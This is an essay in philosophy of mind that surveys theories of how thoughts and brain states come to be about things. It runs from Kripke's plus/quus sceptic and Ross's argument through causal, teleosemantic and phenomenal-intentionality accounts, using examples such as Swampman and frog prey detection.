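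Mistakes cause more trouble. Suppose she often forgets to carry a digit when she is tired. If she meant whatever function her dispositions fit, her tired answers would be correct for some function other than plus. We want to say that she meant plus and got the sum wrong, but facts about what she would say don't seem to determine what she *should* say.

A defender of the dispositional account can reply that the speaker would give the sum if she had unlimited time, memory and attention. But nobody knows what a person with such an enlarged brain would say. We could stipulate that she would still do what she means by "plus", but then the definition relies on the meaning it was supposed to explain. Chisholm's definition of expectation failed in the same way.

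A woman adding long numbers knows the sums of single digits, carries when she has to, and moves one column to the left. She has a disposition to do each of these things, and together they determine the sum of any two numbers, however long. So the sceptic can't just pick a big number and say that her dispositions don't determine the answer. He has to say that some small step would go differently, or that stopping when she dies is part of her method. It is much more natural to say that death interrupts the method, as rust interrupts a clock. I think this is the most promising reply to Kripke, but it is incomplete because we still need a way to tell what belongs to a method from what interferes with it.

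The sceptic's doubt also applies to thoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian observed that the argument relies only on what content is like, not on what has it, so if it works, it works against anything with content. That would include an immaterial soul. If the woman's soul was in some state when she said "plus", the sceptic can ask what made it a state of meaning plus and not quus.

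Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable". The solution he attributes to Wittgenstein stops looking for a fact about a person alone that settles what she means. We may say that she means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with ours often enough. This describes how people decide whether someone has learned to add. But a community, like a single person, has done only a limited number of sums, so the sceptic can ask what all of its members meant.

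### Ross's argument that thought is not wholly physical

James Ross drew a different lesson from quus. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, sets out his argument in three lines:

1. Whenever people think formally, their thinking is determinate.
2. Physical processes are never determinate.
3. So formal thinking can't be a physical process.

Formal thinking includes adding, squaring and reasoning from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Such thinking is determinate if it has one definite form and no other form incompatible with that one. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, denies that formal thinking is *wholly* physical but allows that it may need a physical medium, as a gesture needs a moving body.

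To support the second premise, Ross considers an adding machine. Some function matches addition for every sum the machine will ever do and differs only in cases that would come up after the end of the universe. Even running the machine forever wouldn't settle which function it computes, since two functions can agree on infinitely many cases and differ on others. Kripke's sceptic would say there is no fact about this. Ross concludes that the machine computes neither function and "adds the way puppets walk".

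Most of Feser's defence concerns the first premise. He argues that if we never really add or reason validly, we have been wrong about this all our lives, and mathematics and logic, which science depends on, are undermined. The sceptic's own arguments wouldn't be valid either. The sceptic also has to understand what adding is to deny that anyone adds, and understanding it already requires a determinate thought.

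These are good reasons to believe that people sometimes mean plus. But a physicalist can agree with all of them and reject the second premise, so the argument depends on whether Ross has shown that nothing physical could make it true that someone is adding.

The philosopher Peter Dillard objects that Ross has shown only that we can't tell from our evidence which function a process follows. Feser answers that Ross and Kripke both say explicitly that they are talking about the facts, not our evidence. They do, but Ross's argument doesn't always support that claim. He says that incompatible descriptions of a process will be equally "empirically adequate", and compares this with drawing different curves through the same points. But three photographs of a thrown ball fit many curves even though the ball followed only one.

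Ross could answer that the ball's path is something that happened, while a function also covers cases that never happen. But physical things differ in what they would do in such cases. A machine that computed Kripke's original quus would need a part that checks whether a number has reached 57, and an engineer could open an ordinary adding machine and see that it has no such part. Chalmers made this point against Putnam. Ross would therefore have to choose a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the machine to handle. For such a function, he does have an argument about the facts, but it supports a much weaker claim than the claim that no physical process is determinate.

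Ross also accepts that a falling stone fits some incompatible law just as well as it fits the usual one. This is hard to accept, because physicists take the law of gravity to cover distances at which no two stones will ever be, and Chalmers uses it as his example of a connection that holds in cases that don't occur. Feser replies that the laws are idealisations, which real objects only approximate. But a falling stone comes much closer to the usual law than to one on which stones turn round and rise, so we can still rule out many rival laws even if objects only approximate them.

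It is also unclear whether thinking has to be determinate in the way Ross requires. He allows that a person can add and get the wrong answer, so adding can't consist in producing the sum every time. It must depend on which answer would be right, and a brain process might have that standard without carrying out the function perfectly. The medievalist Robert Pasnau has accused Aquinas of confusing what a thought is about with what the thought itself is like, and some have made the same complaint about Ross. Feser replies that the thought itself is determinate, as well as the function it is about. That is fair, but if the thought is determinate because of its content, Ross still has to show that a physical state couldn't have that content.

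Feser also has to explain why the sceptic's doubt doesn't apply to immaterial thoughts. He says that to mean plus is not to be in some further state that happens to have a content. Smoke, barber's poles and written words could have meant something else because they are things in their own right as well as signs, whereas a concept is nothing but a sign and couldn't have been about anything else. He adds the familiar argument that not every sign can get its meaning from another sign.

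That may be so, but it doesn't show that the signs with meanings of their own are immaterial. If we can say that a thought simply means plus, a physicalist can ask why a brain state couldn't simply mean plus too. Feser would say that a brain state, like smoke, is a thing in its own right and could have lacked its content. This is Burge's argument again, and Buchanan and Grzankowski's reply to it can be made here too.

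Feser's best point is about malfunction. Dillard had said that an "and" circuit is physically different from an "or" circuit. Feser replied that a circuit that behaves like an "and" circuit might be a broken "or" circuit, or the reverse, and that we can't tell which from its physical properties because the answer depends on what its designer intended. When the philosopher Brian Leftow suggested that a thinker's surroundings might settle what the brain's states mean, Feser replied that the physical properties of the brain and its surroundings together don't settle it either.

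This argument works well for circuits, but it is awkward for Feser to apply it to brains. As an Aristotelian, he thinks that living things have goals by nature and that a dog's desire for food is both about the food and entirely material. So he can't say that matter never has aims of its own, and says instead that such aims aren't specific enough for concepts. In an example he borrows from Putnam, a dog is equally satisfied by meat and by a vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes the same, so nothing in its brain seems to stand for meat in particular.

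## Can causes and biological functions make a physical state be about something?

Even if Feser's dog can't tell meat from a good imitation, real meat has often caused the dog's appetite and kept its ancestors alive. Naturalists, who hold that some physical states are about things, have tried to explain content in terms of causes and histories like these.

Dennis Stampe, who revived the causal approach in 1977, asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy when her identical twin, Trudy, looks the same. Resemblance can't decide this, and a photograph of Judy may be a poor likeness anyway. The photograph is of Judy because she stood in front of the camera. Perhaps a thought is about dogs because dogs cause it in a comparable way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, most of the work since then has tried to specify how dogs must cause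 a thought for it to be about them, because many other things can also cause a thought of a dog.

### Dogs, and foxes at dusk

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske made precise the sense in which tree rings carry information about a tree's age. A signal r carries the information that s is F only if the probability that s is F, given r, is 1. He also allowed for what the receiver already knows, k, so the full condition is:

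P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Knowledge is itself about things, so a theory of aboutness can't take the knowledge k for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that Dretske had to replace k with background conditions that simply have to hold. For example, a doorbell's ringing carries information about a visitor only if the wiring is sound.

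A probability of 1 is a strict standard, but with anything lower, information can be lost along a chain of signals, because the whole chain can fail a standard that each link meets. If one signal makes a second 95 per cent likely, and the second makes a fire 95 per cent likely, the first may make the fire only about 90 per cent likely (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025).

Suppose a group of neurons fires 100 times, 90 times because of a dog and 10 times because of a fox at dusk. Suppose also that these proportions match the underlying probabilities and that nothing else makes the neurons fire. Given that they are firing, the probability of a dog is 0.9, the probability of a fox is 0.1, and the probability of a dog or a fox is 1. Only the last meets Dretske's condition, so the firing carries the information that a dog or a fox is present. This is true even when a fox causes the firing, so the firing can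 never misrepresent something else as a dog. If a shaggy sheep also made the neurons fire, the information would be that a dog, a fox or a sheep is present. Fodor named this the disjunction problem. Chisholm had raised much the same difficulty for Carnap with the example of Karl and the fox.

Lowering the standard to 0.9 wouldn't help, because "dog or fox" would still meet it better than "dog" does. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of an object that might be an eagle but is more likely to be an eagle or a crow. He also notes that an inner state usually correlates most strongly with other inner states, though an animal's life may depend on the state's weak correlation with a predator.

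Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state acquires its content while the creature is learning. For example, a teacher shows a child dogs in good light until the state responds to them reliably. New causes don't affect the content after the lessons end, so if a fox then triggers the state, the child mistakes it for a dog. Fodor objected that learning has no clear end. He also argued that a fox appearing just before the last lesson finished would have triggered the state too, so we could equally say that the child had learned to respond to dogs or foxes. The theory can't rule this out by appealing to what the teacher had in mind, because what someone has in mind is what it was meant to explain.

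Stampe proposed counting only what causes the state in normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. But only dogs might trigger the state in good light, while both dogs and foxes trigger it in poor light. Fodor asked why the cause in good light should settle what the state means in poor light. Replying that people get things right in good light assumes we already know what the state means.

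Robert Rupert's "best test" theory (1999) uses rates instead. Rupert limits it to natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, and argues that a mental symbol means the kind that triggers it most efficiently. If the creature with the neurons has met 100 dogs and 200 foxes, dogs have triggered the firing in 90 per cent of encounters and foxes in 5 per cent. "Dog or fox" isn't a natural kind, so the firing means dog. This solves the original example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a small child may think of pigs more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" than on seeing a pig, in which case the child's thought would mean the question.

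These proposals also have trouble explaining why the state is about the dog and not about something nearer the brain. Light from the dog forms an image on the retina, which sends signals along the optic nerve, which trigger the state. If dogs can trigger the state only through such images, an image is present every time a dog triggers it, and a good model of a dog can produce the image when there is no dog. The state therefore correlates with the images at least as well as with dogs. Yet someone who sees a chair walks over and sits on it, which would make no sense if they were seeing a pattern on their own retina.

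### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he first published in 1987, makes no use of normal conditions or lessons. Foxes trigger the dog state only because dogs do, he thought, but dogs don't trigger it because foxes do. If D is the state, D means *dog* when:

1. It is a law that dogs cause D.
2. If anything else causes D, its doing so depends on dogs causing D, and dogs causing D does not depend on it in turn.
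3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

We can test the second condition by imagining each connection broken. If dogs no longer caused D, foxes would stop causing it too, since they cause it only when someone takes them for dogs. If all foxes turned bright green and stopped causing D, dogs would still cause it. So D means *dog*, and a D caused by a fox is a mistake. The third condition rules out cases like Pavlov's experiments, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivating isn't a thought about food. The dependence there lies in the past, since the bell might keep working for a while even if food no longer made the dog salivate.

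The theory can explain, without appealing to a teacher, how a creature could be wrong about foxes its whole life. But the second condition is very hard to satisfy. Adams and Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that a drug or a carefully placed electrode could presumably cause almost any brain state, whether or not dogs caused it too. Brindley and Lewin's electrodes made a blind woman see spots of light in this way. If some possible electrode would cause D independently of dogs, then on Fodor's theory D doesn't mean *dog*, and by the same reasoning hardly any brain state means anything.

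Retinal images are a problem here as well. If dogs changed their appearance, they might stop causing D while the retinal images they used to produce still caused it, so the images' power to cause D doesn't depend on the dogs'. Things that nobody can tell apart raise a different problem. People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that they couldn't distinguish. If jadeite had stopped triggering their thoughts of jade, nephrite would have stopped too, and vice versa. Because this dependence is mutual, the thoughts mean neither mineral. They can't mean jade in general either, because its power to trigger them and that of the two minerals also depend on each other.

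A deeper objection is that the theory may assume what it is supposed to explain. D is a chemical event in a brain, and it is odd that a fox's power to produce it should depend on a dog's power to do so. The obvious explanation is that people mistake foxes for dogs, but they can do that only if D already means *dog*. Fodor could say instead that foxes trigger D because they look like dogs. But then the look seems to be what triggers D, and dogs depend on it just as much as foxes do.

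Fodor offered his conditions as sufficient for content but didn't claim that every meaningful state meets them, so a case in which they fail is not a direct counterexample. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* rejects this defence, arguing that critics needn't limit themselves to imaginary cases in which the conditions hold. That seems fair, because if real brains don't meet the conditions, something else must make our thoughts about dogs be about dogs.

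### What a heart is for

The strip in a thermostat can be wrong about a room only by the standard of the people who wanted the room warm. Proponents of teleosemantics, who hold that a state's content depends on its function, look for a standard that nobody had to set. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Pumping helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, which is part of why hearts exist today, but the noise did not help in this way. Karen Neander in 1991 defined an organ's function as doing whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped an organism's ancestors reproduce and so led natural selection to favour organs of that type.

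In this sense an organ can have a function that it fails to perform, as a damaged pineal gland does when it can't secrete melatonin. A function needn't be performed often either. Sperm have the function of fertilising an egg, though very few ever do. Kripke's sceptic complained that facts about what someone would do don't determine what she should do. A function does set a standard that behaviour can fail to meet, but the standard is modest, because a gland's function doesn't imply that anybody ought to do anything. Functions of this kind would also let the mechanistic account of computation apply to brains, which have no designer.

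A mutation might give some rabbits neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbits freeze. If dogs notice these rabbits less often, the rabbits will leave more offspring and the mutation will spread. The neurons will then have the function of responding to dogs. If they fire at a dog-shaped bush, they aren't doing what made them useful, so the firing can count as a mistake. They can keep this function even if they are wrong nine times out of ten, as long as freezing does little harm and the tenth alarm saves a life. Dretske's original condition would not allow this, because the probability of a dog when the neurons fire would be only 0.1.

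Appealing to function also makes interference with the brain easier to handle. In the false-memory experiment on mice, researchers put a mouse in a second box and used light to reactivate cells that had been active in the first. If the function of those cells is to keep track of the first box, their activity in the second box misrepresented where the mouse was, even though light could trigger them independently of any box.

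### A magnet that leads downwards

Dretske came to hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In 1986 he looked for "nature's way of making a mistake" in a very simple creature, a kind of ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside the bacteria pull towards magnetic north, and they follow that pull down to sediment that contains relatively little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may follow it upwards and die.

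The magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done perfectly. Natural selection seems to have favoured both kinds of indication, since the magnets helped earlier bacteria find the sediment by aligning with the field. Giving the bacterium a second sense wouldn't settle the question, because if it also steered away from light, its inner state might represent "magnetic north or reduced light".

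Dretske proposed that a creature represents something definite only if it can go on learning new ways to detect it. The state could not then represent a fixed list of signals, because the list would keep growing. But this proposal seems to rule out content in the senses animals are born with, and critics dispute whether it solves the problem even for creatures that learn.

Ruth Millikan holds that what the bacterium's magnets represent depends on how they benefit it, rather than on what turns them. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, a set of lecture notes, observes that oxygen doesn't turn the magnets at all, and that north is no use to the bacterium for its own sake. The magnets benefit the bacterium by getting it out of oxygen-rich water. On Millikan's view, the bacterium that follows the bar magnet has therefore made a mistake.

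### Fly, food or small dark thing?

Millikan's general theory treats every representation as a message between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau, who developed a similar theory, uses the example of monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. These responses are good ways to deal with leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, so the calls represent those animals.

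For Millikan, a representation's content is the condition that explains how consumers benefited from responding to it in the past. A honeybee returning from a source of nectar dances for the other bees, and the direction and length of the dance vary with the location of the nectar. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. Bees that flew there after watching this dance fed the hive because there was nectar at that spot. Gravity also had to stay constant, but this was true whatever dance the bees had seen, so gravity isn't part of the content.

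A frog flicks out its tongue when something small, dark and moving crosses its view, and most such things around it are edible insects. Its visual system is the producer of an inner state, and the mechanism that controls its tongue is the consumer. The tongue mechanism helped earlier frogs when it brought them something nourishing, so Millikan concludes that the inner state represents food.

Neander, whose theory focuses on the system that produces a representation, denies this. She holds that a sensory state represents what the visual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. The eyes and brains of earlier frogs responded to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had, so she thinks the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. Other philosophers, such as Manolo Martínez, think it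 represents a fly, because being a fly explains why the same object is small and dark and also good to eat.

These answers disagree about when the frog is wrong:

| What the frog snaps at | If the content is *fly* | If it is *food* | If it is *small, dark, moving thing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Right | Right | Right |
| A small beetle it can digest | Wrong | Right | Right |
| A dark pellet rolling past | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
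| An experimenter's hand, after brain damage | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Neander also has an answer to the problem of the retina. The frog's visual system responds to insects by responding to the light they reflect. Natural selection favoured the response to light because it was a means of responding to insects, not the other way round. So the content is the distant thing, not the light.

Millikan's theory has the advantage of explaining why frogs have the state at all, but it can make contents implausibly specific. A frog doesn't benefit from eating an infected fly or from snapping at a fly when a crow is nearby, so Neander argued that on Millikan's theory the state should mean something like "uninfected food with no crow about". Millikan replied that the state could mean this only if the visual system were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, which it isn't. That restriction is sensible,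 but it relies on what the producer can detect, and a frog's eyes can't detect nourishment either. Millikan can still say that small dark shapes carried information about food, but not about infection, in the places where frogs evolved.

In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a creature called the kimu to challenge Millikan's theory. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, and every morning they climb a hill to look at the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorf this way. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly approach a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them. Pietroski thinks the kimu are just looking for red things, as Neander's theory implies. Millikan accepts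 her theory's strange result. She answers that a state needn't represent what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food, which is not a visible property.

### The toad and the cardboard strip

Neander argued that her answer fits the way neuroscientists explain vision, and she drew on the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments with toads. Ewert put a hungry toad in a glass container, moved pieces of cardboard around it and counted how often it turned towards them. When a narrow strip moved lengthwise, as a worm does, the toad turned towards it, and did so more often as the strip got longer, up to a point. When the same strip stood upright and moved sideways, lengthening it made the toad lose interest. The toad was also attracted to small squares, but it ducked or backed away from large ones.

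Ewert found cells in the optic tectum, a part of the midbrain, whose firing rates varied with the cardboard shapes in much the same way as the toad's behaviour did. Electrically stimulating the tectum could make a toad turn and snap with no prey in view. When he damaged a nearby region that normally inhibits these responses, toads tried to catch almost anything that moved, including large objects that healthy toads avoid.

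To explain this behaviour, neuroscientists need to know how the toad's brain picks out a shape moving lengthwise, but they don't need to mention nourishment. Neander concludes that the toad's visual state represents a certain combination of size, shape and movement. Her view still allows the toad to misrepresent what it sees, because when a toad with brain damage snaps at a hand, it is responding to something its visual system was not supposed to treat as prey.

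The experiments are good evidence about what triggers the cells, but Millikan can accept all of it because she already distinguishes what triggers a state from what the state represents. Neander needs the further claim that the content should be whatever explains how the toad recognises its prey. An explanation of why toads prosper by catching things that look like worms would have to mention food. Shea thinks the use of content in science is justified because it explains success and failure, and a toad that eats cardboard has clearly failed in one sense.

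Karl Bergman has suggested accepting that the frog's state has no fully definite content, in a way that resembles ordinary vagueness, and argues that human beliefs needn't share this defect. For frogs and toads this is reasonable, and it would explain why philosophers have argued about them for so long. (Some philosophers doubt that functions ever yield content, however sophisticated the creature.)

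### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by pure coincidence, causing particles to come together as an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and starts talking about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If functions come only from past selection, none of its organs has a function and none of its brain states is about anything.

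On this view, Swampman would differ from Putnam's two Oscars, who have thoughts about different liquids, because he would have no thoughts of this kind. Many people find this very hard to believe, since Swampman seems to want to go home and to know the way.

Neander replied that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about such a case. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye comes from a process of selection, so we habitually infer functions from appearances. Swampman's eyes only look as if they are for seeing, and she thinks the appearance of thought may mislead us in the same way. Millikan and Neander also compare thought with water. In 1700 it was natural to suppose there could be water that wasn't H2O, but that turned out to be impossible. If having thoughts is a matter of having a certain history, a Swampman with thoughts is impossible too.

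Millikan added that science studies kinds whose members resemble one another for a reason. What we know about one human being helps us predict what another will do because they share ancestors. Swampman resembles us only by accident, so he doesn't belong to the kind that psychology describes.

The comparison with water rebuts the claim that an intuition alone refutes the theory, but it gives no reason to think that thought depends on history. Millikan tries to give one with her argument about kinds, which Shea finds inadequate. He says that if our predictions would succeed for Swampman just as they do for us, then we and Swampman presumably share some present property that makes them succeed. Millikan hasn't explained why psychology should ignore that property in favour of ancestry.

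Papineau replies instead that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so the theory could be true even if Swampman would have thoughts. This avoids the conflict but raises a serious problem, because if a creature could have thoughts without any history of selection, it is hard to see how having thoughts could simply *be* having states with such a history.

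### Functions from learning

Evolution can't be the direct source of most human thoughts, since no ancestor gained anything from thinking about carburettors, for example. Millikan answers that new states can derive functions from the mechanisms that produce them. An octopus's skin may take on a pattern that no octopus has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of concealing the animal, because the mechanism that produced it has that function. Similarly, if babies have an evolved mechanism for recognising individual faces, the state it produces in a particular baby may have the function of tracking that baby's father.

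Shea accepts this for specialised mechanisms but doubts it works for general ones. Someone who hears a loon sing may learn to recognise its song through a mechanism that finds patterns in any sound. The function of finding patterns doesn't determine whether the state the listener acquires is about loons, that one loon or a pattern of sound waves.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske suggested that learning could create functions directly. Suppose an animal sees a light, happens to reach to the right and gets a peanut. If such lights regularly accompany peanuts on the right, the animal will learn to reach right whenever it sees one. The inner state caused by the light now controls the movement because it indicated that a peanut was on the right, and what it indicated is its content. This account doesn't require an evolutionary history involving lights or peanuts.

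Shea generalises this idea. His theory starts with the outcomes a system produces, such as reaching food. An outcome is *robust* if the system produces it in response to different inputs and under different conditions. It is *stabilised* if having produced it before helps to explain why the system produces it now or why the system still exists. Shea allows three ways for this to happen: natural selection, learning from feedback, and helping an organism to stay alive. He calls a robust outcome a *task function* if it is also stabilised or if a designer intended it. Inner states get their content from the relations to the world that explain how the system performs its task functions. These relations include correlation and structural correspondence, such as the match between a map and a city.

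Shea agrees with Millikan that Swampman has no contents when he first appears, but for a different reason. We use content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, and a creature that has done nothing has no successes to explain. But Swampman can soon acquire contents. Suppose he tries several doors, finds food behind a green one and goes back there the next day. Part of the explanation is that one of his brain states correlates with the food's location. If someone then moves the food and he still goes to the green door, he has made a mistake by a standard that comes from his own short history.

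This answer is better than denying that Swampman could ever think because he lacks the right ancestors. It still implies that he knows nothing about his friends when he first greets them, but that is easier to accept if his inner states start to acquire content within hours. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that a theory based only on evolution would also struggle with language models, which did not evolve, whereas Shea's theory leaves open whether training could give their inner states functions.

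Shea's conditions are fairly easy to meet, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't produce a robust outcome, but one that also responds to changing light does, to a minimal degree. Tyler Burge objects that theories of this kind imply that plants and bacteria have representations, when describing the causes of their behavior would explain just as much. Peter Schulte suggests requiring a sense that can keep track of a constant feature while its effects on the body vary, as human vision does when a friend walks away and her image on the retina shrinks. That would exclude most plants, but the requirement doesn't follow from the idea of function. Shea also limits his theory to states such as those that guide a person's steps along a crowded street, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states.

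### From a frog's fly to a belief about Vienna

Functions explain misrepresentation better than anything else in these theories, since a state can fail to do what it is for. They have more trouble with errors that everyone has always made. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers the possibility that nothing is really coloured. Our experiences of red would then always be wrong in the same way. Redness would never have caused such an experience or helped anyone to survive, so neither causes nor functions seem able to make the experience be about redness. A teleosemanticist can reply that the experience represents some property that surfaces do have, such as the way they reflect light. That may be true, but it seems wrong to let a theory of content decide whether colours exist.

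Functions narrow down what a state represents, but not always to one thing, as the frog shows. They may also help somewhat with Kripke's problem. When a woman learning to add forgets to carry, she gets corrected, and those corrections are part of why she now carries. This gives us grounds for saying that carrying is part of her method and that tiredness interferes with it. But if a teacher corrects her, we also need to explain the teacher's grasp of addition. Feedback from the world would be better, such as finding that there are too few plates for the guests.

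The simplest thoughts about things that don't exist are fairly easy to explain. When a rabbit freezes at a bush, its alarm can represent a dog that isn't there because such alarms helped rabbits survive when there was one. Thoughts about unicorns are harder to explain, because no unicorn ever caused anything or benefited any creature. Fodor could say that a law connects unicorns with thoughts of unicorns even though there are no unicorns. But laws connect kinds of things, and people have also had thoughts about Vulcan, a single planet that astronomers once wrongly believed existed. The usual solution is to say that such thoughts are built from parts. A thought of a unicorn might combine representations of a horse and a horn, each with its own history. The same approach could account for desires that have probably never helped anyone reproduce, such as a desire to bury a broken phone under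 a magnolia tree. But it requires an account of how the parts combine and how complicated thoughts about democracy or quarks come from simpler ones, which nobody has worked out in detail.

These theories explain aspect least. Neander's theory distinguishes representing something as small and dark from representing it as food, because a frog's eyes respond to one property and not the other. It is less help in explaining how someone can think of a single thing in two ways. Causes don't distinguish the Greeks' thoughts about Hesperus from their thoughts about Phosphorus, and functions don't either, because if either kind of thought had the function of tracking anything, it was Venus. Most teleosemanticists don't claim to explain this difference, only which thing a thought is about. One option is to say that the two thoughts have different vehicles, so a Greek could accept one and reject the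 other without noticing the conflict. But different vehicles can present the planet in the same way, as two copies of the word "Hesperus" do.

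## Does aboutness require consciousness?

For some Greeks, thinking of Hesperus may have been a different experience from thinking of Phosphorus. Some philosophers build on this idea and hold that original intentionality comes from conscious experience. They call this kind of aboutness phenomenal intentionality. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is something it is like to taste an apple.

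According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), relatively few philosophers hold that only conscious experiences have aboutness. Most defenders of phenomenal intentionality theory say that whatever else has aboutness gets it at least partly from conscious experience. Many of their opponents accept the much weaker claim that some experiences are about things simply by being the experiences they are.

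Horgan and Tienson (2002) argue for the theory by describing ordinary experience. Suppose a woman sees a picture hanging crooked, and a brain in a vat has had exactly the same experiences as her all its life. Her experience is accurate only if there is a picture hanging crooked in front of her, and the same condition applies to the brain's experience. The two share only their experience, so experience alone seems to set this condition. Which particular picture she sees still depends on her surroundings, as in Putnam's example of the two liquids. But her surroundings can supply an object only because her experience already specifies what sort of thing would fit.

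This argument is most convincing for perception, and even there Papineau disagrees. According to Mendelovici's *Truth and Content in Sensory Experience* (2023), he denies that conscious features alone can make sensory experiences true or false. In *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, Bailey and Richards (2013) object that the argument doesn't establish that experience and content vary together in the way it requires. They are especially doubtful about thoughts that go beyond perception.

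### Everywhere or nowhere

Galen Strawson, in *Real Intentionality v.2* (2005), starts from things that have no experience. A puddle reflects the church of San Vitale, tree rings carry information about a tree's age, and a fingerprint on a guitar identifies the person who left it. It is tempting to say that these things are about a church, an age and a person. Strawson argues that anyone who says so will have to say it of almost everything:

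1. Every effect carries information about its cause.
2. If that is enough to make a reflection be about a church, it also makes the flight of a football be about the kick.
3. Any extra condition that admits the reflection, or an insect or robot without experience, and keeps out the football is arbitrary.
4. So if anything without experience has original aboutness, nearly everything has it.

"If any photo has it, so does any photon," he writes. He thinks the puddle seems special only because we imagine someone standing where the reflection is visible. Traffic noise also disturbs the water, but we aren't inclined to say the ripples represent the traffic.

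The third step is the one to question, because teleosemantics adds a condition that puddles don't meet. They have no functions and can't get anything wrong. Strawson replies that a particle might anomalously enter a state that it normally enters only when it meets another kind of particle, and that some people would call this misrepresentation. He admits that requiring a function tied to survival would exclude almost everything in the universe, but not embryos or single cells. He thinks that excluding those too would only reflect our special interest in things that move around and pursue goals.

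Attributing aboutness to cells counts against a theory, but it is very different from attributing it to footballs. Nothing selected the particle for entering its state, so a teleosemanticist needn't say that it made a mistake. Strawson's deeper objection is that none of these lines is metaphysically fundamental. He may be right, but some things are alive even though there is probably no fundamental line between living and non-living things.

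His better objection is the Pure Observer, an imaginary creature that thinks about the weather but can't act on anything. Its thoughts could be right or wrong even though they never had anything to do with its survival. Like Swampman, it is a problem for theories that tie all content to biological function, and defenders of those theories can reply to both cases in similar ways.

Strawson also argues that a state without experience would be about far too many things. He imagines a robot that collects purple pyramids. Pyramids cause certain states in it, but so do the light they reflect and the signals from its sensors. Engineers train the robot in a simulation, then move it to a real room with the same layout. Strawson says that its states are still no more about real pyramids than about its own input signals, and that it was never mistaken about anything. But a person secretly put into a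 perfect simulator would be mistaken about nearly everything, because she would take herself to be seeing real objects. In his view, only consciously taking an experience to be of something in this way can single out one link in the chain of causes as what the experience is about.

Neander's appeal to natural selection also singles out a link in the causal chain in the frog's case, so Strawson is wrong to say that only experience could do this. But selection can't settle some other choices.

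### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In Quine's example, wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. Collections of these parts cause everything that rabbits cause, and evolution can't favour a response to rabbits over a response to the parts. Pitt (2024) argues in *The Quality of Thought* that theories based on causes and functions will therefore always leave a thought with several possible contents. Kripke's plus and quus pose a similar difficulty.

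Horgan and Tienson say that there is plainly a fact about whether someone is thinking that rabbits have tails or that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. The two thoughts are different experiences. The main reason for the theory is that experience seems to give a thought one definite content, where causes and functions leave several possible.

The argument depends on there being an experience of *thinking* itself, beyond mental pictures and inner speech. Horgan and Tienson point to the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about relatives who visit or about going to visit them. It sounds the same either way, but they find that hearing it with one meaning is a different experience from hearing it with the other. They also mention reaching for a tool that is out of sight in a cabinet while talking about something else. They say there is something it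 is like to think that the tool is in the cabinet, even though no words for it go through one's head.

Opponents answer that pictures and feelings might account for the difference. To rule this out, Angela Mendelovici compares two people who each look at a figure and think "megagon." One is looking at a figure with a million sides and uses the word correctly. The other is looking at a figure with a thousand sides and wrongly believes that "megagon" is the word for it. Both figures look like circles, so the two people have the same picture and word in mind but different thoughts. However, nobody can have both people's experiences and compare them. Robert Wilson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tried a test on himself. He thought that George Bush was president, with images of a televised speech running through his mind. After a break, he had the same thought again and noticed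 nothing Bush-like about it. Because careful people report different things when they look inward, their reports are weak support for either side.

Even if there is such an experience, it faces the objection from Kripke's sceptic that an inner feeling could accompany either plus or quus. Defenders reply that the experience is the woman's grasp of addition, not something that accompanies it. Strawson imagines someone asking how experience can determine what a thought is about, and answers, "Ah, it just can." Pitt likewise treats the link between an experience of this kind and the property it represents as primitive, meaning that nothing further explains it. Every theory has to leave something unexplained, but people who leave this link unexplained can't fairly complain that it is mysterious how a function could give a state its content.

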